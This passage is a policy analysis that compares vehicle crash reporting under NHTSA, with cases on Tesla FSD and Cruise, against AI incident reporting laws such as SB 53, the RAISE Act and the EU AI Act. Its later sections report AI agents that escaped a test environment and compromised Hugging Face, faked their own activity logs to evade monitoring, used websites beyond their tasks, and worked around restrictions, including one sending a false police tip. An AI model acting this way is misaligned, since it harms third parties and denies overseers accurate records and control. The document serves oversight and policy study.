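ODI opened the low-visibility case in October 2024 after finding four crashes in companies' reports under the order. FSD relies only on cameras to monitor the road, and its software is supposed to detect when their view is poor and warn the driver. By March 2026, ODI had identified nine relevant crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes ODI had reviewed, the system gave no warning or gave one only just before impact. ODI upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

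ODI learned of seven of the nine crashes from reports under the order or the news media, and of the other two from Tesla. None came from its complaint database. The preliminary evaluation covered 2.4 million vehicles, so nine crashes is about 0.4 per 100,000 vehicles. That is far below the rate for the rusting Mazdas, so an alarm based on rates would have had little chance of finding this problem.

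NHTSA opened the traffic violation case in October 2025 with 44 complaints and 14 reports from the order and the media. Drivers said their cars had gone through red lights, turned into oncoming lanes or driven straight ahead from a lane marked for turning. Only three of the 44 complaints involved a crash, compared with 11 of the other 14 reports, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). Nearly all of the complaints described incidents that a system built only on crash reports would have missed, though relying on complaints alone would have left out most of the crashes.

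Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that investigators could reproduce the fault by driving through it again. Tesla has since taken action on the problem there, but that does not show whether FSD misreads similar lights elsewhere, so ODI was right to look at the behaviour in general.

| | Low visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
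| Opened | October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Complaints to ODI | None by March 2026 | 44 at opening, 62 by December 2025 |
| Reports from other sources | 9 by March 2026 | 14 at opening, 18 by December 2025 |
| Crashes | 9 by March 2026 | 14 at opening |
| Latest official step found | Information request, July 2026 | Extension of Tesla's deadline to April 2026 |

Drivers notice some failures more easily than others, which probably explains most of the difference in complaints. A driver whose car sets off through a red light knows at once that something is wrong and can report it even if nobody is hurt. A driver heading into low sun can see the glare, but not that the cameras have lost the car in front. If the road happens to be clear, nothing bad happens and the driver has no reason to complain. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) makes a similar point about the nine crashes,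 in which drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to step in.

AI systems that do not drive can also fail in ways that users notice and ways that they don't. If an AI agent deletes the wrong folder, its user will probably notice. But a summary of a scanned medical record may look good even if the system could not read half the pages. Because a lack of complaints is weak evidence that such unnoticed failures are rare, a developer should have to search its own logs for cases where the system lacked information but continued anyway.

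Crash reports also omit dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused a crash. The petition about Tesla's Robotaxis speeding in school zones listed no crashes, so the order did not require Tesla to report the incidents the petition described.

### Slow answers

ODI's investigation of low visibility has moved slowly. The preliminary evaluation took 17 months, against a target of eight. In July 2026 ODI asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, test results in fog and glare, and everything connected with an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in 2021. The title suggests that someone at the company saw value in radar, but it doesn't show what the document contains or whether its author was right.

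In December 2025, ODI sent Tesla a long list of questions in the traffic violation case. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks how many miles drivers had covered with FSD engaged. For each crash, it asks for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation and for Tesla's view on whether an attentive driver could have intervened. That last question is central to any system that relies on human supervision, because the driver's legal responsibility does not help much if the car turns into oncoming traffic with half a second's notice.

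Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026. Reuters' *Tesla gets 5-week extension in US probe of Full Self-Driving traffic violations* (2026) reports that the company asked for more time to review thousands of records by hand. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) then gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its account of the crashes. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that ODI had upgraded or closed the case.

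Some of this delay is understandable, because questions about a fatal crash need careful answers. But a company that has to search thousands of records by hand has not organised them for safety work. A regulator could require AI developers to label serious incidents by type, version and date as they occur, so that most of the information is ready when an investigator asks for it.

### Late reports

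The fatal crash in the low-visibility case happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on an update to its visibility warnings the next day. The order then in force required companies to report a death within one day of learning of the crash, so the dates alone do not prove a violation. The one-day gap between the report and the start of work on the update suggests that reporting a crash and fixing its possible cause were closely connected inside Tesla.

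Other crash reports have also been late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, a check on whether a company has obeyed a legal requirement, after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Tesla had sent many of these reports in a single batch. It blamed the delays on a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA wanted to know how extensive the delays were and whether any reports were still missing.

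In the low-visibility case, Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. ODI believes Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period as a result. If so, the true number of low-visibility crashes could be well above nine.

Honda's missing early warning reports had similar causes, which is a good reason to expect the same causes at AI companies. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an event also rewards poor detection. The regulator should therefore publish each company's typical gap between incident and report. NHTSA already publishes the month of each crash and the month of its report, so researchers can estimate this gap for vehicles. A long gap gives inspectors a reason to check when the company's staff first learned of the incident, though it does not prove wrongdoing.

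### Cruise's incomplete report

A crash report can be on time but still misleading. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

The next day, Cruise sent NHTSA a report that described the collision but left out the dragging, which staff already knew about. The follow-up report after ten days also left it out. Human drivers might also have hit someone thrown in front of the car, but few would have driven on with a person underneath, so the omission hid the most important fact about the software.

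In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to give the agency more detailed reports for at least two years. Two months later the company admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000. Both payments were small compared with the billions it had spent on robotaxis.

California's vehicle regulator did far more damage to Cruise's business. Three weeks after the crash, it suspended the company's permits for driverless cars, partly because it said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the country, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The crash itself and the cost of the programme also contributed to that decline, so it is hard to say how much the bad reporting mattered. Still, California had more leverage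 through its power to suspend permits than NHTSA had through fines.

The form also made the omission easier, because the company writes the narrative and chooses where it ends. For any death or serious injury, an AI regulator should require the original log or video from before and after the harm, and should ask directly what the system did after the harm. A company could still lie, but it would have to alter evidence or give a false answer, and employees are less likely to go along with that than with an incomplete narrative.

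### Recall by software update

A carmaker can carry out a recall by sending new software to its cars. By law, it must still report the recall to NHTSA and notify owners, as with any other recall, but nobody has to visit a dealer. Cruise recalled 950 robotaxis this way in November 2023 to change what they do after a collision.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, after NHTSA had spent over two years investigating crashes with Autopilot engaged. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part, and concluded that the system did too little to keep drivers paying attention. Tesla disagreed with the analysis but sent out an update with more prominent alerts, extra checks on when drivers could use the system, and suspensions for those who repeatedly failed to pay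 attention.

An update can reach cars far faster than a conventional repair, and Tesla could begin updating its cars within days. But in April 2024 NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the update was adequate. It was concerned about 20 crashes it had identified in updated cars and about the results of its own early tests. Drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

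Those 20 crashes don't prove that the update failed. If the same cars had crashed 40 times over the same distance before the update, the crash rate would have halved. NHTSA needed crash and mileage figures from before and after the update, but the order provides only crash data. The opt-in feature is easier to judge, because drivers who ignore the road are probably the least likely to choose stricter monitoring. An optional safeguard will therefore tend to miss the drivers who need it most.

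An update can also bring back an old problem. In February 2023 Tesla recalled over 360,000 cars because FSD could, among other things, drive straight through a junction from a turn-only lane. Drivers described the same behaviour in the traffic violation case two and a half years later. The cause may be different, since Tesla had changed the software a lot by then.

Companies can also send out a fix without calling it a recall. In October 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla why it had updated Autopilot to detect emergency vehicles' lights without filing a recall. In April 2025 Tesla said publicly that a new way of processing camera data eliminated the problem with glare. Nearly a year later, ODI still did not know when Tesla had released that update or which cars had it. According to Tesla's analysis, its update to the visibility warnings might have affected three of the nine crashes.

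AI developers change their systems even more often, and most changes have nothing to do with safety, so a duty to announce every change would give the regulator more notices than it could review. The duty should apply when a developer makes a change in response to a reported harm, or when it tells customers or investors that it has solved a safety problem. The developer should then have to give the regulator the release date, the share of users who have the new version, and the results of the same test run before and after the change.

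## AI incident reporting rules and what they have caught

NHTSA's crash reporting order covers only AI that drives vehicles. California, New York and the European Union have written reporting laws for other AI systems, aimed mainly at the companies that build the largest models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models left a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI notified the EU of the incident, but California officials said it fell below the state's reporting threshold.

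### Who has to report, and by when

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

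New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. The reasonable-belief condition fixes a weakness in the vehicle rules, which let a carmaker postpone its five-day deadline by delaying its decision that a defect exists.

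Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also starts in 2027 with a 72-hour deadline, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

The EU's AI Act has two incident reporting rules. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay, but sets no deadline in days. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers of these systems must report to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of a serious incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the limit falls to 10 days for a possible death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

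Article 73 has little to apply to yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and its rules for those built into regulated products to August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU: general-purpose models | EU: high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Developers of the most powerful models | Providers of the systems |
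| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay | 15 days |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | National market surveillance authority |
| Can the public file? | Yes, about critical safety incidents | Yes, about critical safety incidents | Companies building on a model can complain of a breach | Anyone can complain of a breach |
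| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Yes, with enforcement since August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 in practice |

Both state laws require every frontier developer to report incidents, but they penalize only "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, for failing to report. A smaller company that trained a very large model could ignore the duty without risking a fine. The penalties for large developers are also modest. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

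### What counts as a critical safety incident

The two state laws list the same four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
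- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

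Under this definition, a company would not have to report the theft of its most dangerous model until somebody got hurt. SB 53's whistleblower section uses a slightly wider definition that also counts thefts that damage property, so an employee could have legal protection for revealing an incident that the company had no duty to report.

The words "single incident" exclude harm spread across many separate events. GM's compensation fund approved claims for more than 100 deaths linked to its ignition switch, but those people died in many separate crashes. If a chatbot gave thousands of people dangerous dosage advice in separate conversations and 100 of them died, the developer could argue that no single incident had harmed more than 50 people and that it had never lost control of the model. Under the EU's definition, a malfunction that led directly or indirectly to one death would be enough.

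The EU definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act left this definition unchanged. It fits ordinary consumer complaints much better than the state definition does, but it still requires actual harm, so it excludes most near misses.

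### Why California and the EU treated Hugging Face differently

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The reason is clear for the first three kinds of event. Nobody was reported dead or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI had lost control of its agents for a time, but loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury.

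It is harder to tell whether the incident was of the fourth kind. An investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research groups, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. The agents were in a cybersecurity test, but SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke the deceptive behaviour, and a test of hacking skill isn't obviously designed to make a model falsify its logs.

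The state's conclusion then depends on whether the deception demonstrated a "materially increased catastrophic risk". One could argue that it did, because a model that can hide an unsupervised cyberattack is more dangerous than one that can't, or that it didn't, because this attack came nowhere near killing 50 people. The law leaves the first judgement to the developer, which has a strong incentive to decide that it didn't. Snow's office defended the narrow threshold to Mission Local, saying that the law was never meant to cover all security breaches at AI companies.

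It is also unclear whether EU rules required a report of the attack. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably fell outside the definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the listed harms. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. European Commission guidelines support reporting because they count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raises the question of whether the AI Act applies to models that escape during testing.

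OpenAI's notification therefore doesn't prove that the EU's legal threshold is lower. The company may have reported out of caution, or because it had already decided to make the incident public. Its later conduct suggests that it reads the reporting duty fairly narrowly. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a separate incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also hadn't reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board.

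The notification led to further scrutiny. The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their summer incidents insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. In California, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI even though the incident had not been reportable. A state can still investigate when its reporting threshold is high, but its officials depend on someone else to tell them what happened.

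### How officials and the public found out

In most of the incidents that have become public in 2026, the first warning came from outside the legal reporting channels:

| Incident | How it came to light | Known delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents compromise Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it | OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, about two months earlier |
| OpenAI agents use RubyGems | Independent security researchers | About four months |
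| OpenAI agents take over a German website | Reuters | About four months |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI emailed a general government inbox | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
| Gemini hacks three companies during an outside lab's test | Google confirmed it when the Wall Street Journal asked | Nearly two months |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | Anthropic disclosed it | About two months |

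OpenAI disputes part of the RubyGems account. It says its agents used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they looked for security flaws to exploit.

The table shows only incidents that somebody made public, so we can't use it to work out what share of all incidents the laws have caught. Developers may have filed confidential reports in California, but Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly privacy committee that oversees SB 53, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with" the law.

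The delays in the table have different causes. OpenAI knew about the Australian breach but chose to finish its investigation before telling the government. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A short deadline would deal with that kind of delay. The EU's rules for high-risk systems sensibly address this delay by letting a provider send an incomplete report and add to it later.

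A reporting deadline is much less effective when the developer hasn't noticed the incident. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version of Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), though their site had marked the tip as spam.

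Suppose a reportable AI incident occurs on 1 July and the developer discovers it on 1 September. California's 15-day deadline would expire on 16 September, 77 days after the incident. New York's 72-hour deadline would expire 12 days earlier, on 4 September. Under either law, most of the delay comes from the 62 days the developer took to discover the incident. Tesla's late crash reports had a similar cause.

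None of these laws sets a standard for how quickly a developer must detect an incident. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to follow what they publish. A company that promised to search its agents' logs every week and didn't would therefore be much more likely to face a penalty than one that promised only to "monitor for incidents."

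Anthropic called the impact of its models' actions minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The false tip would not have been a critical safety incident under either state law. But near misses like this are worth reporting, because a model that can submit a form on a police website without anyone at the company noticing for weeks could do something worse the same way.

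### What reports contain and who can read them

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require only four items on a reporting form: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. They do not require the model's version, the company that deployed it, or any logs. The two offices could ask for these details, and New York's has explicit power to write further reporting rules. Without the details, officials would face much the same problem as ODI's analysts, who had to write back to carmakers to find out what had allegedly gone wrong.

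Members of the public can use the form too, but each office "shall" review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. Public reports must also meet the same definition of an incident, and hardly anyone outside a developer could know that a model had deceived its monitors. The form is of no use to someone whose chatbot gave bad medical advice, so it is a poor substitute for a complaint system.

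Employees are much better placed to know about incidents. SB 53 bans retaliation against staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. In September 2026, New York's attorney general opened a confidential portal for AI workers to report unsafe conduct (Laguerre, 2026, *New York Opens Portal for Unsafe AI Reports*). Unlike NHTSA's whistleblower program, SB 53 does not give employees who come forward a share of any penalty.

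The public will see very little of the incident reports. Both states exempt them from public records laws. California's office will produce an anonymised annual summary from January 2027, and New York's from January 2028. With perhaps two or three reports a year, a summary could include little more than the number of reports without revealing the developers' identities. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that officials may pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, so people outside the receiving office could still learn from them.

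New York will also publish a list of large frontier developers, which must file a statement with the new office and help fund the office. The list is useful because a similar one might have helped NHTSA notice sooner that a recreational vehicle maker had sent it nothing for ten years. Large developers in both states must also send officials summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

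### Federal agencies

Fischer and Presta point out that no federal law clearly requires AI companies to report such incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits. The accord may improve their internal checks, but it does not create a statutory duty to report.

Both state laws let the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of each report. California could accept a federal rule without asking for copies, in which case its emergency office might no longer be notified directly of incidents at companies based in the state.

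The federal government can also demand records of AI incidents under general consumer law. In mid-October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It did not need an AI reporting law, or a finding that an incident had passed some threshold, to demand them.

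The subpoenas show that a general regulator can compel evidence about AI failures, but the reported demands concern what the companies know about their own incidents, so they are not evidence that consumer complaints can reveal such failures. To test the value of complaints, a researcher would need to group the AI complaints already sent to the FTC or the CFPB by product and type of failure, then check whether any group appeared before the developer acknowledged the problem. Researchers have applied the same test to vehicle complaints and recalls.

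Criminal law is a weaker tool because the main federal computer crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. When an AI agent breaks into a computer without being told to, it is hard to identify a person who intended the break-in.

### Proposals to widen the rules

Wei and Heim list seven choices in designing an incident reporting system: its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, which types of incident count, how close to harm an event must come, how officials enforce reporting, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. Current proposals disagree most about incident types, closeness to harm, and enforcement.

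GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published by a research organisation in September 2026, responds directly to the Hugging Face incident. It makes seven recommendations:

- include near misses in mandatory reporting
- cover incidents during training, testing and a developer's internal use
- require independent investigation of the most serious incidents and near misses
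- make it easier to trace an agent to whoever is running it
- specify which data developers must preserve
- pilot "safe harbours", which protect companies that report early and candidly
- make developers plan their fixes, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons with other companies

The first two would probably have made the Hugging Face incident reportable in California, and perhaps the RubyGems incident too. An earlier plan, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), would require reports of national security threats only after a company has deployed a system. The Hugging Face incident began inside a company's test, so a regime limited to deployed systems could have missed it. Events since that proposal better support GovAI's wider scope.

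The case for independent investigation is also strong. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but limited them to events from an 18-day period between late June and mid-July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the researchers agreed not to examine how effective its safeguards had been or how well it had responded. They learned much more about the agents than about the company. ODI's investigators can demand records that a carmaker would rather withhold, and investigators of AI incidents would need a similar power.

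Tracing agents also matters for public complaints. The owner of a hijacked website may see strange traffic without knowing which company's agent caused it. The CFPB's form asks customers to choose a company from a list, which would not help that owner. A regulator would either need reliable agent identifiers or have to accept complaints against an unknown developer and trace the agent itself.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations, voluntary reports, and "citizen reports" from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Dixon and Frase found only two organisations collecting AI incident reports from citizens at the time. California law now provides for all three kinds. It requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, allows the public to report them, and encourages developers to report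 incidents with smaller models. But its definition of a critical safety incident was written for catastrophes, so the public channel can't do the main job of citizen reporting, which is to reveal problems that companies missed or kept quiet about.

The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, objects to basing reporting rules on model size. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that risk depends more on how much autonomy a system has, where someone uses it, and which tools it can operate. They cite a June 2026 experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Developers can't see what happens on other people's machines, so requiring them to report incidents would reveal nothing about such a worm. Matias and Zhang therefore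 want reports from the whole chain of companies that supply and deploy AI.

The criticism of compute thresholds is right for ordinary harms. A small model that unfairly rejects job applicants can do more damage than a huge one that writes poems. But a compute threshold lets a company work out before training whether the law will apply. "High autonomy" is much harder to define and to check from outside. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, taking into account whether companies can predict who is covered and whether outsiders can verify it.

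Matias and Zhang also warn that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators. The faked logs in the Hugging Face case support this. GovAI's recommendation to preserve data would therefore help only if developers keep records that the model cannot edit. Investigators should treat a model's explanation of its own conduct as a lead to check against those records.

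### Burden, liability and secrecy

A duty to report near misses could easily produce too many reports. If a developer's agents carried out a million tasks a day and tried something they lacked permission to do in one task in 10,000, that company would have 100 near misses a day, or 36,500 a year. A law covering only the most serious one in 1,000 would produce about 37 reports a year, which a small office could read. NHTSA rejected near-miss reports for automated vehicles partly because of the workload, but that isn't a good reason to ignore every near miss. The difficult part is writing a severity test that companies can't avoid by interpreting it in their favor, as the argument over the fourth kind of critical safety incident shows.

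Companies also worry that a candid report will be used as evidence against them. The RAISE Act does not let individuals sue over violations, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else caused the harm. Neither state law offers a company protection for reporting promptly. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports cheaper to file.

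GovAI's safe harbour would address the fear of liability, but it is hard to combine with strict enforcement. Wei and Heim suggest separate systems for learning from incidents and for holding companies to account, while GovAI would put safe harbours, mandatory reports and independent investigations in one regime. A safe harbour also needs a deadline, or it would reward companies that report as late as Honda did. A narrow version could reduce the penalty for a prompt report while leaving the logs available to investigators and courts.

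The argument for secrecy is strongest in the first days after an incident, when publishing a method of attack could help someone repeat it. California's legislature exempted incident reports from public records law, saying disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses getting timely information to "the right sets of actors". Both points justify keeping some technical details from the public, but the danger usually falls once developers have fixed the flaw, and California's exemption has no expiry date. Tiered disclosure would be enough to keep the attack method secret.

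Secrecy also makes it harder for other developers to learn from an incident. If one company reports privately that its agents escaped through a certain kind of weakness, its competitors may repeat the mistake. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, other developers found and disclosed similar incidents of their own. They probably would not have looked if OpenAI had only sent a confidential report to one state office.

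### The AI laws beside the vehicle and finance systems

The EU has the strongest remedies of the three AI regimes. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The state laws include penalties but give the offices that receive incident reports no power to order a fix.

| | NHTSA | CFPB | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
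|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public intake | Any suspected vehicle defect | Any problem with a financial product | Critical safety incidents only | Critical safety incidents only | Complaints about breaches of the Act |
| Threshold for company reports | Claims, warranty data and known defects; certain crashes of automated vehicles | None; each complaint goes to the company | Injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception by a model | Same as SB 53 | Serious harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment |
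| Company duties | Report regularly, answer investigators and recall defects | Answer complaints, usually within 15 days | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay or within 15 days, depending on the system; investigate if high-risk |
| Publication | Complaint text and investigation summaries; most company data confidential | Company, type of problem and type of response; no new narratives | Anonymised annual summary | Anonymised annual summary and a list of large developers | No routine publication of individual reports |
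| Power to compel a remedy | Can order a recall | Can seek refunds and penalties through enforcement | Penalty up to $1 million; no power to order a fix | Penalty up to $3 million; no power to order a fix | Can order risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
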